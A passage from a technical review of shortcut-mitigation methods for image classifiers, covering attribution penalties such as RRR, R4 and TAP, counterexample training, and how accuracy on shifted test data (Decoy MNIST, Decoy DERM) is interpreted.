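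Heo and colleagues respond by adding the RRR penalty to PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex. Their proposition gives little support for this. In a linear model, the squared error averaged over Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ equals the ordinary squared error plus $\sigma^2 \sum_d w_d^2$, summed over the irrelevant features. That sum is exactly what RRR penalises, so adding RRR to Avg-Ex would have the same effect as increasing the noise. Any further benefit in deep networks must come from something the linear model leaves out. Their gradient measurements on the half-image decoys suggest one possibility, that the two methods suppress a decoy in different ways.

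### R4, step by step

R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons", is the objective that *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* proposes for bounding the gradient throughout a region. Its penalty is

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \varepsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\rVert_2 .$$

One training update would go like this:

1. Take a training example with its mask and compute the ordinary loss.
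2. Consider every change $\xi$ to the masked features of length less than $\varepsilon$, leaving all other features as they are.
3. For each change, compute the input gradient at the altered example and keep its masked entries.
4. Find the change that makes the norm of those entries largest.
5. Add that norm, times $\lambda$, to the loss and update the parameters.

Step 4 is intractable even for fully connected networks, so here too there are three approximations. Rand-R4 draws random changes and keeps the largest value it finds. Adv-R4 starts at the training example and repeatedly steps uphill, projecting back into the allowed region after each step. Cert-R4 passes intervals forwards through the network and then backwards through the gradient computation, which takes at most four times the usual computation. For each gradient entry, this gives a range containing every reachable value, and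 Cert-R4 uses the end further from the gradient at the training example.

Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 can only underestimate the true maximum. On the staircase, Adv-R4 would start on a flat step and have no slope to follow, while Rand-R4 could land on a ramp by chance. Cert-R4 would cover every ramp within reach, but it overestimates the maximum, and its bounds get looser as networks grow. In the paper, Cert-R4's accuracy dropped quickly when the architecture differed from the tuned one.

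The objective penalises the size of the gradient, but the formulas used to approximate it in Rand-R4, Adv-R4 and Cert-R4 measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the training example. For $f = 5s$, where $s$ is the shortcut, the gradient is 5 everywhere. The objective therefore gives a penalty of $5\lambda$, while the three formulas give zero, even though the output depends only on the shortcut. Adding the RRR penalty would fix this, because the size of the gradient at a nearby point can't exceed its size at the training example plus the size of the change between them.

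Words can't be changed by small amounts, so for text the method swaps words from a list of known shortcut words. The random version tries several substitutions. The adversarial version goes through the shortcut words in order and replaces each with the substitute that gives the largest gradient. Here the formula does use the gradient's size.

The paper also argues that R4 handles large masks better than IBP-Ex does. For a linear model with $k$ irrelevant features, it bounds the norm of their weights by $\sqrt{k}\,\tau/\varepsilon$ under IBP-Ex and by $\tau$ under R4. These bounds aren't comparable, because $\tau$ is a change in output in the first and only makes sense as a gradient in the second. A linear model also has the same gradient at every input, so R4 penalises the same quantity as RRR here.

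### Activations inside the network

Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcut signals can re-emerge in deep convolutional networks after training with RRR or RBR. They added letters that revealed the diagnosis to the corners of chest radiographs, trained ResNet-18 on these radiographs, and displayed the activations for three images after each of the network's four blocks. With both methods, the letters could reappear in the deeper blocks. Three images are weak evidence, and the activations show only that information about the letters was present, since later layers might not have used it.

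Their remedy, the Targeted Activation Penalty (TAP), is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\lVert D(m, l) \odot A^{l} \big\rVert_1 .$$

$A^l$ is the map of layer $l$'s activations, summed over channels. $D(m, l)$ is the mask, widened by one pixel on every side and then shrunk to layer $l$'s size. In practice Zhang and colleagues penalise only some layers, such as the output of each block. TAP needs no second derivatives, and ResNet-18 trained with it at 36.7 updates per second, almost as fast as without it.

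TAP is harder to satisfy with a hidden shortcut than RRR because it constrains values rather than slopes. The staircase has a slope of zero at all ten shades but a different value at each, so it can satisfy RRR and still encode the shade. If every unit that responds to the swatch were at zero for all ten shades, later layers couldn't distinguish the shades.

To block the shortcut completely, TAP would have to switch off every unit whose receptive field (the part of the image that affects it) touches the shortcut. In deep layers, receptive fields are much larger than the mask with its one-pixel margin, so units outside the mask can still carry information about the shortcut. The skin-lesion photographs pose another problem because only some of them contain a patch. If TAP silences the region under the patch, later layers can use the blank region to detect that a patch was there.

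Pixel masks are no help when the shortcut is a colour cast or a change in brightness that covers the whole image. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety* (2024), handle such cases with RR-ClArC, which needs only a label $t$ for each image, 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if it is absent. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer. The direction that represents the shortcut is

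$$h = \sum_{x,t} \big(a(x) - \bar a\big)\big(t - \bar t\big),$$

where the bars denote averages. They then freeze the network up to that layer and fine-tune the rest, $\tilde f$, with the penalty

$$\big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2 .$$

This makes the output flat along $h$ at each training example. It can also apply to only one class, which is useful when a feature is a shortcut for that class but legitimate evidence for another.

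The method depends on an accurate $h$. Dreyer and colleagues added known shortcuts to images and compared $h$ with the average change in activations. The cosine similarity was over 0.9 when $h$ came from the formula above, and under 0.6 when it came from support vector machines and other standard classifiers. The penalty has no effect on the part of the true change that lies at right angles to $h$. That part has 80% of the length of the whole change at a similarity of 0.6, and 44% at 0.9. Even with a perfect $h$, the method would still have RRR's weakness between the training examples.

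### Changing the training images

It's also possible to leave the loss alone and train on altered copies of the images,

$$\tilde x = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot r ,$$

with the original labels. If $r$ is random, or comes from another class, $\tilde x$ is a counterexample, an image in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer or none. If $r$ is a constant and the mask covers the whole background, only the foreground is left.

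Counterexamples reduce the benefit of using the shortcut by making it less predictive in the training data, whereas the other methods leave it as predictive as before and penalise the model for using it. The size of the reduction depends on the ratio of counterexamples to original images. With one randomly shaded copy for each original decoy digit, the shade still matches the label in 55% of the images. If the copies replaced the originals, the shade would match in 10%, the rate expected by chance.

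Filling the masked region with a constant value is less reliable. A painted-out ellipse still has the outline of a patch, so a model can learn to predict benign from the outline. A model trained only on foregrounds may also do badly on images with real backgrounds. Similarly, the skin classifier that Nauta and colleagues retrained without patches did badly on images that contained them.

Dropping every photograph that contains a patch avoids having to fill in the patches, but it would discard almost half of the benign images in the archive. Dreyer and colleagues object that cleaning the data requires full retraining and either shrinks the dataset or takes an impractical amount of work. Counterexamples are easy to make for a grey square, but convincing ones are much harder to make when the shortcut overlaps the core feature.

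### When the penalty covers core features as well

Hong, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed what happens when a penalty doesn't separate core features from shortcuts. Their model is a linear layer over identified core features, unidentified core features and shortcuts. A pretrained network supplies the unidentified core features and the shortcuts mixed together, so the usual penalties fall on both. They did not study attribution penalties.

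In a linear model, the gradient with respect to a feature is its weight. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is therefore the RRR penalty with a mask that covers the unidentified core features as well as the shortcuts.

Suppose a core feature $u$ and a shortcut $s$ each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the target is exactly $u$. Without a penalty, least squares gives $u$ a weight of 1 and $s$ a weight of 0. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 on both weights changes them to 0.725 and 0.225. The penalty moves weight from the core feature to the shortcut because splitting weight between two similar features reduces the sum of squared weights.

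This example contradicts one of the paper's propositions, which states that an L2 penalty never increases the weight on a shortcut. The proof shows that weights shrink along certain combinations of features, but not that each weight shrinks. The paper's simulations are consistent with the example. When the shortcut was correlated with unidentified core features, the L2 penalty increased the model's dependence on the shortcut. An L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of absolute weights, also increased it. L1 can move all the weight onto the shortcut if that one feature can replace several core features.

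All the penalties worked in the linear model when the shortcut was correlated only with identified core features, which the L1 and L2 penalties do not penalize. They failed in a multilayer network even under this condition. One penalty did better in the harder linear cases because it weights each feature by the inverse of its estimated causal effect, so it penalizes almost only the shortcut if the estimates are accurate.

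An accurate mask does the same for RRR. In the two-feature example, penalising only $s$ leaves the weights at 1 and 0. A mask that also covers the core feature brings the problem back. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* tested R4 with masks that were enlarged, shrunk, slightly shifted or far out of place, and the enlarged masks did the most damage.

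## What accuracy on shifted test data can and cannot show

The usual evidence that a method worked is accuracy on a shifted test set, whichever quantity the method penalises. Researchers build these sets in several ways, and the same model can score quite differently on two of them. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. AUROC was 92.3% on test images with the same imbalance, 79.0% when half of each class had the watermark, and 86.3% when no image had one.

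The difference probably arises because AUROC depends only on how the model's scores rank the images. Leaving out every watermark shifts all the scores in roughly the same direction and preserves most of the ranking. Putting watermarks on a random half of the images raises only those images' scores, which disrupts the ranking.

### Ways to shift the shortcut

Randomising the shortcut breaks its link with the label and leaves the images looking much like the training images. Ross and colleagues randomised the shades of their swatches. Dembinsky and colleagues used ten classes of clothing, and in their shifted test each inserted shortcut matched the label one time in ten.

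Reversing the shortcut makes a harsher test, because the shortcut then always indicates a wrong class. Heo and colleagues gave each test digit the decoy of a different, randomly chosen digit. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog and fish, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one of their test sets, every object has a background from the next class in the list.

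A third option is to replace the shortcut with a constant value. Heo and colleagues had no leaf photographs from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background of their test images with the average pixel value of the training set. They chose the average to avoid shifting the overall pixel distribution. This method removes the shortcut without adding a misleading cue, so it may not reveal a dependence that reversing the shortcut would.

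Noise can also hide the shortcut. Heo and colleagues repeated the leaf test with three strengths of background noise. Weak noise leaves the shortcut visible, and *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) uses Gaussian noise because it preserves the image content. So a model that keeps its accuracy under weak noise may still be using the background. Strong noise hides the background but produces images unlike any in the training data.

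Researchers can compare existing groups of images without editing them. For the skin lesions, they compare benign photographs with and without a patch. But lesions photographed with patches may be easier to classify even if the model doesn't use the patch. Heo and colleagues note that these lesions consistently appear at a smaller scale, which may be why. The comparison also can't measure the most dangerous error, classifying a cancer as benign because of a patch, since no malignant photograph has one.

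### Relative core sensitivity

Some networks tolerate noise well wherever it falls, so their accuracy changes little whether the noise covers the shortcut or the core feature. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, correct for this with relative core sensitivity (RCS), which they adapted from a similar measure in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. Let $\mathrm{acc}^{(C)}$ be the accuracy with noise everywhere except the core region, and $\mathrm{acc}^{(S)}$ the accuracy with noise on the core region only. Then

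$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}^{(C)} - \mathrm{acc}^{(S)}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{\mathrm{acc}^{(C)} + \mathrm{acc}^{(S)}}{2}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with mean accuracy $\bar a$. If the mean is below ½, the gap is widest when $\mathrm{acc}^{(S)}$ is 0, and otherwise when $\mathrm{acc}^{(C)}$ is 1. RCS therefore runs from −1 to 1, though Heo and colleagues multiply it by 100. A noise-tolerant model with accuracies of 90% and 80% and a more fragile one with 60% and 30% both get an RCS of 0.33.

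Singla and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. They first enlarge the core region, because their masks often miss part of the object. They count everything outside the enlarged region as non-core, whether or not it predicts the label.

RCS can be misleading on its own. A model with an $\mathrm{acc}^{(C)}$ of 20% and an $\mathrm{acc}^{(S)}$ of 0% gets a perfect score of 1, although it misclassifies four out of five images when noise is added outside the object. The score can also rise without any change in how the model handles the shortcut. If $\mathrm{acc}^{(C)}$ stays at 60% while $\mathrm{acc}^{(S)}$ falls from 30% to 20%, RCS rises from 0.33 to 0.50 only because the model has become more sensitive to noise on the object. It makes sense to read RCS alongside $\mathrm{acc}^{(C)}$.

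### Estimating how often a model follows the shortcut

A simple model of behaviour converts shifted accuracy into a rate of reliance. Suppose a classifier follows the shortcut on a share $r$ of inputs and ignores it on the rest, where it is correct with probability $a$. With $K$ classes and a randomised shortcut, following the shortcut gives the right answer one time in $K$. Accuracy on the randomised test is then

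$$A = (1-r)\,a + \frac{r}{K}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{a - A}{a - 1/K}.$$

Under reversal, following the shortcut always gives a wrong answer, so $A = (1-r)\,a$ and $r = 1 - A/a$.

Ross and colleagues' network scored 96% on ordinary digits. After ordinary training on decoy digits, the same architecture scored 55% on test digits with random swatches. With $a = 0.96$, $A = 0.55$ and $K = 10$,

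$$r = \frac{0.96 - 0.55}{0.96 - 0.10} \approx 0.48 .$$

They do not report this figure, which is calculated here from their two accuracies. It suggests that the network followed the swatch on about half the test digits. With reversed swatches, the same $r$ would give 50% accuracy, slightly below the 55% with random swatches. The choice of test matters much more with two classes, where the same $a$ and $r$ would give 74% with random swatches and 50% with reversed ones.

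The estimate is rough because $a$ comes from a network trained on images without swatches. A network that could use swatches may have learned the digits less well, and if its $a$ were 0.80, $r$ would be 0.36. If instead it followed the swatch mainly on digits that are hard to read, the remaining digits would be easy, so $a$ would be close to 1 and $r$ would be 0.50. Real networks also combine evidence from both features on the same image, so $r$ summarises their behaviour but doesn't describe how they work.

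In-distribution accuracy gives a second estimate that doesn't require $a$. If the shortcut matches the label with probability $p$ in the in-distribution test set, accuracy there is $A_{\mathrm{ID}} = (1-r)a + rp$. Subtracting the randomised accuracy gives

$$r = \frac{A_{\mathrm{ID}} - A}{p - 1/K}.$$

For the decoy digits, $p$ is 1. Ross and colleagues report a training accuracy of 99.6% but no accuracy on new images with matching swatches. Using the training accuracy instead gives an $r$ of 0.50, which is probably slightly too high because networks usually do better on images they trained on.

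### The share of the gap closed

Raw accuracies are hard to compare between benchmarks, because some shortcuts do far more damage than others. It helps to express a method's gain as a share of the gain that was available:

$$g = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}} .$$

Here $A_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the shifted accuracy after ordinary training, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the shifted accuracy of a reference model trained on data without the shortcut. On the original decoy digits, a method that reached 86% would have closed 31 points of the 41-point gap, or 76%.

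If all three models have the same $a$, substituting the formulas for $A$ gives

$$g = 1 - \frac{r_{\text{method}}}{r_{\text{ordinary}}} .$$

The share of the gap closed then equals the proportional fall in reliance on the shortcut. This holds for any number of classes and for both randomised and reversed tests.

Problems often come from the reference model. Friedrich and colleagues trained one on decoy-free versions of their digit and clothing images, but had none for their skin-lesion data. Rieger and colleagues trained one for skin lesions by leaving out every training photograph with a patch. On test photographs without patches, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was only 0.03 higher than that of a model trained in the ordinary way, and the standard deviation between runs was as much as 0.012. Dividing by such a small gap would make $g$ very noisy. The value of $g$ can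 also exceed 1 if the reference model performs worse because it had less training data.

### When shifted accuracy is high

If a penalised network scores within one point of the clean 96% on randomly shaded swatches, then by the first formula it follows the swatch on at most about 1.2% of the test digits. This rules out the staircase classifier, which would score about 10%. It is also good evidence that training has removed the shortcut, at least for the changes the test included.

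A test that reshuffles the ten training shades doesn't cover a red swatch, a larger one or one in the middle of the image. Even within the tested range, an average can hide rare but severe failures. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a 50-layer network correctly classified 75.6% of objects on backgrounds from random classes. Yet for 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. A single insect background could cause this error for as many as 52% of the objects that weren't insects. A search over many backgrounds will also find some failures by chance, so 87.5% is not an estimate of $r$. The figure matters most where somebody might choose the background deliberately, or where a damaging background is common.

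Accuracy can also stay the same while predictions change, for example if new swatches correct the prediction on 3% of images and make it wrong on another 3%. Running the model on several versions of each image and counting the changed predictions would reveal this.

Some dependence on a shortcut appears only when the core feature is unclear. For example, a skin classifier might add up log-odds. A clear lesion contributes 5 towards "malignant" or "benign", a patch contributes 2 towards "benign", and the absence of a patch contributes 2 towards "malignant". On sharp photographs, the lesion always outweighs the patch, so randomising the patches leaves accuracy at 100%. On a blurred photograph of a melanoma, the lesion might contribute only 1. The classifier then gives a 95% probability of cancer without a patch and 27% with one.

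The patch also affects this classifier's confidence on sharp photographs. For a clearly benign mole, the classifier gives a 0.1% probability of cancer with a patch and 4.7% without. A clinic that refers every patient above 2% would refer this patient only without the patch, although the predicted class is the same in both cases. Accuracy doesn't measure this difference, but a metric based on probabilities, such as cross-entropy, would.

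Dembinsky and colleagues used a test that can find such dependence. They showed their models the garment alone on a plain background, then the shortcut alone, and calculated

$$\Phi = A_{\mathrm{FG}} - A_{\mathrm{SC}},$$

the accuracy on garment-only images minus the accuracy on shortcut-only images. The imaginary skin classifier would get every shortcut-only image "right". However, a model has nothing else to go on when the core feature is missing, so a high $A_{\mathrm{SC}}$ means only that it can use the shortcut. It may still ignore the shortcut when the garment is visible.

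Removing the object from an image can also leave clues about what it was. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained on objects against black backgrounds correctly classified about 23% of images without the object, compared with 11% for guessing. They attribute the above-chance accuracy to the size of the box they had removed the object from.

### When shifted accuracy is low

A model can score low on shifted test data even if it no longer uses the shortcut. Suppose a strong penalty has made a network less sensitive to the whole image, so that it ignores the swatch completely but recognises only 70% of digits. With $a = 0.96$, the first formula gives an $r$ of 0.30, although the true value is 0. The second formula correctly gives 0, because this network scores 70% on both test sets. The over-smoothing that Heo and colleagues observed with RRR could produce such a result.

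A network may also have learned too little about the core feature because, once the swatch predicts nearly every training label, the cross-entropy is small and training does little to make the network learn handwriting. If a penalty then reduces reliance on the swatch without the network learning the digits properly, accuracy will be low on both in-distribution and shifted data. Reporting both accuracies helps to separate these cases from continued use of the shortcut.

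Shifting the data can itself lower accuracy. Clark and colleagues also trained networks on photographs without watermarks, so these networks could not learn that watermarks go with dogs. Their AUROC was 89.8% on unmarked test images, 87.1% when half of the images had a watermark, and 84.7% when most of the dogs and few of the cats had one. Networks that had seen watermarks equally often on cats and dogs scored between 88.6% and 89.2% on all three test sets. The drop for the networks trained without watermarks must therefore come from the unfamiliar mark or from the parts of the animal that it obscures.

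Xiao and colleagues control for such artefacts with a test set in which each object has a background from another photograph of the same class. The 50-layer network scored 96.3% on the original images, 89.9% on these and 75.6% on backgrounds from random classes. The 6.4-point drop between the first two scores comes from cutting and pasting and from removing the object's own surroundings. Only the further 14.3-point drop comes from changing the class of the background. With nine classes, the second formula gives an $r$ of 0.16 for that drop, compared with 0.23 for the full 20.7 points.

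An equivalent control for painting out a patch would be to paint the same shape over plain skin elsewhere in the photograph. If that lowered accuracy just as much, the drop would be little evidence that the model relied on the patch.

### Choosing the penalty strength

All of these scores depend on the strength of the penalty, and in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide to choosing that strength. With $a = 0.96$, a network that follows the swatch on 48% of digits has an in-distribution accuracy of 98%, while one that ignores the swatch has 96%, so choosing the network with the higher accuracy would mean choosing the one that uses the shortcut.

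Many researchers therefore use shifted data to choose their training settings. Heo and colleagues reversed the decoys in both their validation and test digits. They tried four RRR penalty strengths, from 1 to 1,000, and four weight decay strengths. The tuning mattered a great deal. The chosen RRR network averaged 72.5% on the digits with reversed decoys, but other runs scored 39% at a penalty strength of 5 and 50% at 100.

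Dembinsky and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and, according to their main text, kept the one with the highest accuracy on the randomised test set, though their appendix says they tuned the strength on the validation set. Choosing a strength and reporting accuracy on the same test set makes a method look slightly better than it is. If a penalty had no effect and chance moved each score by half a point (one standard deviation), the best of five would still beat the average by about 0.6 points, a noticeable part of the largest gain from attribution penalties, 1.6 points. Dembinsky and colleagues also found that selecting for a different goal, such as plausible heat maps, could change which training objective looked most successful.

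Ross and colleagues' rule of making the penalty and the cross-entropy roughly equal in size is the most practical of these options for someone who has no shifted data. In their experiments, following the rule led to the range with the highest test accuracy, and being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, though this evidence comes from the people who proposed the rule.

Sometimes a method gets too little tuning. When Rieger and colleagues compared their own method with RRR on skin lesions, memory limits forced them to use small batches and a low learning rate for RRR, and they could not search a wider range of settings. A poor result under these conditions is weak evidence about what RRR can do.

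Scores from tuning on shifted data show what someone can achieve if they can already test for the shortcut. Anyone with masks for the swatches can build such a test by swapping swatches between validation images. But they could also train on the swapped images, which would be simpler than penalising attributions. A penalty has the clearest advantage when convincing edits are hard to make, but this also makes it hard to build a shifted validation set.

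Tuning the penalty strength on one kind of edit can also favour a value that works only for that edit. A stricter procedure would be to tune it on swapped shortcuts and report accuracy on a different change, such as new shapes, colours or positions.

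## Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST

Decoy MNIST is the easiest dataset on which to test whether a shortcut survives training, because the grey squares are easy to repaint. Attribution penalties also look best on it. RRR usually restores the accuracy that the same network reaches without decoys when the swatches are small, but it falls well short when the decoys fill half the image. Both versions are called Decoy MNIST, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one a paper used.

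### Small swatches in the corners

On the original version, which has 4 by 4 pixel swatches, Ross and colleagues' small network scored 55% after ordinary training, compared with 96% on plain MNIST. With the penalty applied to the swatches, it scored about 96% on the decoy version too. That figure is approximate because they report the result only in a bar chart.

They also reached the baseline without any human masks. They trained a network normally, marked the pixels with the largest gradients in each image (often those above two-thirds of the maximum), and used them as the mask for a second network. One round was enough, and after several more, some networks went back to using the swatches, perhaps because the growing mask by then covered so much of the handwriting. Someone without shifted test data would therefore have to look at the heat maps to decide when to stop.

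Other groups have repeated the main result with convolutional networks. Rieger and colleagues averaged thirty runs per method and got 60.1% accuracy with ordinary training, 99.0% with RRR and 97.2% with their own method, CDEP. Expected Gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, scored 97.8%. CDEP's memory savings did not appear on this small network, where it used about 50% more memory than RRR and took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 11.2 for RRR.

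Zhang and colleagues tested each network twice, once on digits with matching swatches and once with the swatches permuted at random. Permuting the swatches sharply reduced accuracy for networks trained the ordinary way, but barely changed it for those trained with RRR, RBR or TAP. This comparison is better evidence than a single score on shifted data, because only the swatches differ between the two test sets.

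### Seven ways of training on digits and clothing

*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) reports the widest comparison. XIL is explanatory interactive machine learning, in which a person corrects a model's explanations. The comparison covers the decoy digits and Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which puts the same swatches on small grey images of ten kinds of clothing. The network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and each figure is the mean of five runs. The results for single methods also appear in the earlier typology by Friedrich and colleagues, so the two papers amount to one experiment.

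The table gives accuracy on test images with random swatches. The share of the gap closed is calculated from these accuracies, with the network trained without decoys as the reference.

| Training | Digits, accuracy (%) | Digits, gap closed | Clothing, accuracy (%) | Clothing, gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 0% | 58.3 | 0% |
| Without decoys | 98.8 | 100% | 89.1 | 100% |
| RRR | 98.8 | 100% | 89.4 | 101% |
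| RBR | 99.1 | 102% | 87.6 | 95% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 101% | 87.7 | 95% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 93% | 78.6 | 66% |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 91% | 76.7 | 60% |
| HINT | 96.6 | 89% | 58.2 | 0% |

The methods differ little on Decoy MNIST, where each closes about nine-tenths of the gap or more. The shares above 100% reflect differences of 0.3 points or less. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, RRR still closes the whole gap, and RBR, the influence-function method of Shao and colleagues, closes nearly all of it. Training on counterexamples does as well as RBR on both datasets without penalising any attribution, so it is hard to beat when a shortcut is this easy to edit.

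The Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP do much worse on clothing, but this may be mostly because they made the network worse at recognising clothes, rather than because it still uses the swatch. On the training images, where the swatch gives the right answer, they scored only 90.2% and 89.8%, against 98.7% for RRR. Their accuracy then fell by 11.6 and 13.1 points on the test images, compared with 9.6 points for the network trained without decoys. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a network that fits its training images less closely also tends to lose less on new ones. Some of the 11.6 and 13.1 points could therefore still be due to the swatch.

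HINT failed more clearly, scoring 99.0% on the training images and 58.2% on the test images, almost the same as ordinary training. Rewarding attention to the garment did not stop the network from using the swatch. It is unclear why the same reward worked on digits.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried the methods in pairs. Adding RRR to HINT raised accuracy on clothing from 58.2% to 89.4%, and adding counterexamples raised it to 87.3%. On digits, however, RRR with HINT scored 94.4%, lower than either method alone. The best combination on clothing, RRR with RBR, reached 89.5%, almost no better than RRR alone. Their stated reason for combining methods is that other attribution methods can still mark the swatch after RRR training.

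### When colour carries the label

A swatch in a corner is separate from the digit, so a mask can cover the swatch without covering the digit. Rieger and colleagues also built ColorMNIST, where this is impossible because the shortcut is the digit's own colour. Each digit class has its own colour in the training images, and the test set inverts the colours. Ordinary training and RRR both had 0.2% accuracy on the test set. Expected Gradients reached 10.0%, the rate for guessing, but only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image.

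CDEP, which penalised only single pixels, scored 31.0%. Accuracy rose with the strength of the penalty, so the decomposition seems to pick up colour. But a network that used only shape should score close to 99% here, so colour still decided most predictions. Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the images to grey would solve the task, but they kept the colours to measure how much a penalty could help.

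### Decoys that fill half the image

Heo and colleagues made a harder version of Decoy MNIST because all the methods had done about equally well on the original. In their version, the digit fills one half of the image and the decoy fills the other, with the sides chosen at random. Each test digit comes with the decoy of a different digit. They used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units.

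Ordinary training scored 15.1%, which Heo and colleagues describe as slightly better than random guessing. The right comparison is with 0%, the score a network would get if it always followed the decoy, so even the ordinarily trained network was using some of the handwriting.

CDEP, which had scored 97.2% in its own paper's test with small swatches, scored 14.5% here. A penalty on integrated gradients scored 26.7%. RRR scored 72.5%, slightly ahead of the robust training methods PGD-Ex (67.6%) and IBP-Ex (68.1%). Avg-Ex, which only adds random noise to the decoy, scored 29.5%. Combining RRR with either PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex gave 96.9%.

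There is no reference score for this network without decoys. If we use 96.9% as a substitute, RRR closed 70% of the gap, PGD-Ex 64% and the integrated-gradients penalty 14%. The averages also don't show large differences between digits. RRR's accuracy on its worst digit was 46.2%, compared with 95.8% for PGD-Ex with RRR.

Heo and colleagues explain the combination's success with the gradient measurements described earlier. RRR left a tiny gradient on the decoy half but also shrank the gradient on the digit half, while IBP-Ex left a larger decoy gradient but a much smaller ratio of decoy gradient to digit gradient. Dividing the decoy gradient by this ratio roughly gives the digit gradient, about 0.009 for RRR and 130 for IBP-Ex. Each method makes up for the other's weakness, and Heo and colleagues report that the combination had both a small decoy gradient and a small ratio.

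This explanation is plausible but incomplete. IBP-Ex scored four points lower than RRR despite having a ratio five times lower, although the ratio should be a better guide than gradient size. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant changes the size of its gradients but not its predictions. Gradient size and the ratio both describe tiny changes to training images, whereas the test replaces the whole decoy.

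It's also uncertain how much of RRR's shortfall comes from the decoy. Heo and colleagues don't report accuracy on new digits with matching decoys, which would show whether the RRR network had trouble with the handwriting itself. If most of its errors come from the decoy, the network is relying on a hidden shortcut.

Their tuning results fit the idea that a network has to see large changes to the decoy during training. Accuracy was 19.1% when PGD-Ex could change each decoy pixel by at most 0.1. It rose to 62.5% with a limit of 1 and 74.6% with a limit of 2, then fell to 57.0% with a limit of 5. When RRR was added at a strength of 1, accuracy was between 93.8% and 97.5% for every limit from 1 to 5, and 59.5% for a limit close to zero.

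CDEP and integrated gradients were also much more useful when combined with PGD-Ex, raising its accuracy from 67.6% to 84.8% and 80.5%, respectively. Not every attribution penalty improved PGD-Ex. On a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, a penalty on the network's attention maps scored 19.0% alone, and adding it to PGD-Ex changed accuracy from 64.6% to 63.1%.

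There are two reasons for some caution about the exact figures. The tuning results contain no RRR run above 64.1%, so the reported 72.5% probably also depended on the choice of weight decay. The 64.1% run also has the same average, worst-digit accuracy and standard deviations as the paper's entry for group DRO, a method that uses group labels instead of masks, so one of the entries is probably a copying error. Group DRO raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, and the groups here are the ten digits. The decoy predicts the label equally well in all of them, so there is no obvious reason for reweighting to help so much.

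### A 2025 re-run, and Decoy DERM

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* used small corner swatches again, with a fully connected network containing one hidden layer of 512 units. It also introduced Decoy DERM, which adds a coloured patch to a corner of small skin-lesion photographs. The patch's colour matches the label in the training images and is random in the test images. The patch covers more of the image than the swatch does on the digits. A network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers sorts the photographs into two classes.

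| Training | Decoy MNIST, average (%) | Decoy MNIST, worst digit (%) | Decoy DERM, average (%) | Decoy DERM, worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 22.4 | 50.3 | 48.4 |
| RRR | 92.2 | 85.4 | 68.4 | 68.3 |
| RRR on smoothed gradients | 93.3 | 85.3 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| IBP-Ex | 89.7 | 83.7 | 68.9 | 67.5 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 93.1 | 88.1 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 71.1 | 69.5 |
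| Adv-R4 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| Cert-R4 | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.2 | 78.1 |

On Decoy DERM, ordinary training scored 50.3% with a standard deviation of zero between runs. We would expect this if every run followed the patch on every photograph, because the random patches in the test set would then determine the predictions. The penalties clearly reduced this dependence, but it is hard to tell how much remained because the paper gives no result for networks trained without decoys. Such a network should do at least as well as Cert-R4. If so, RRR closed at most 86% of the gap between ordinary and decoy-free training on the digits, and at most 65% on the lesions.

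The worst-class figures for Decoy DERM are probably too high. For RRR, the worst class has a mean of 68.3% and a standard deviation of 8.8 points, while the average over both classes is 68.4% and varies by only 1.7 points. The average can be this stable only if one class does well in the runs where the other does badly. The worst-class figure seems to be the lower of the two classes' means over all runs. If so, the worse class in a typical run would score several points lower.

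A bigger problem is that ordinary training used no weight decay in this comparison, while RRR used a tuned amount. As noted earlier, RRR's accuracy on the digits depended on weight decay but not on the share of images with masks. One of the shares tested appears to be zero, because Cert-R4's accuracy collapsed at that share. Without masks, RRR is ordinary training with weight decay, so weight decay probably produced much of RRR's 28-point gain over ordinary training on the digits.

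The older experiments don't have this problem, because each used the same weight decay with and without the penalty. Ross and colleagues set it to 0.0001, and Rieger and colleagues to 0.001. In both, only the penalised networks ignored the swatch. But neither group tuned weight decay for the ordinary network, so a stronger setting might have helped that network ignore the swatch too.

### Several tests under one name

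| Source | Construction | Network | Ordinary (%) | RRR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
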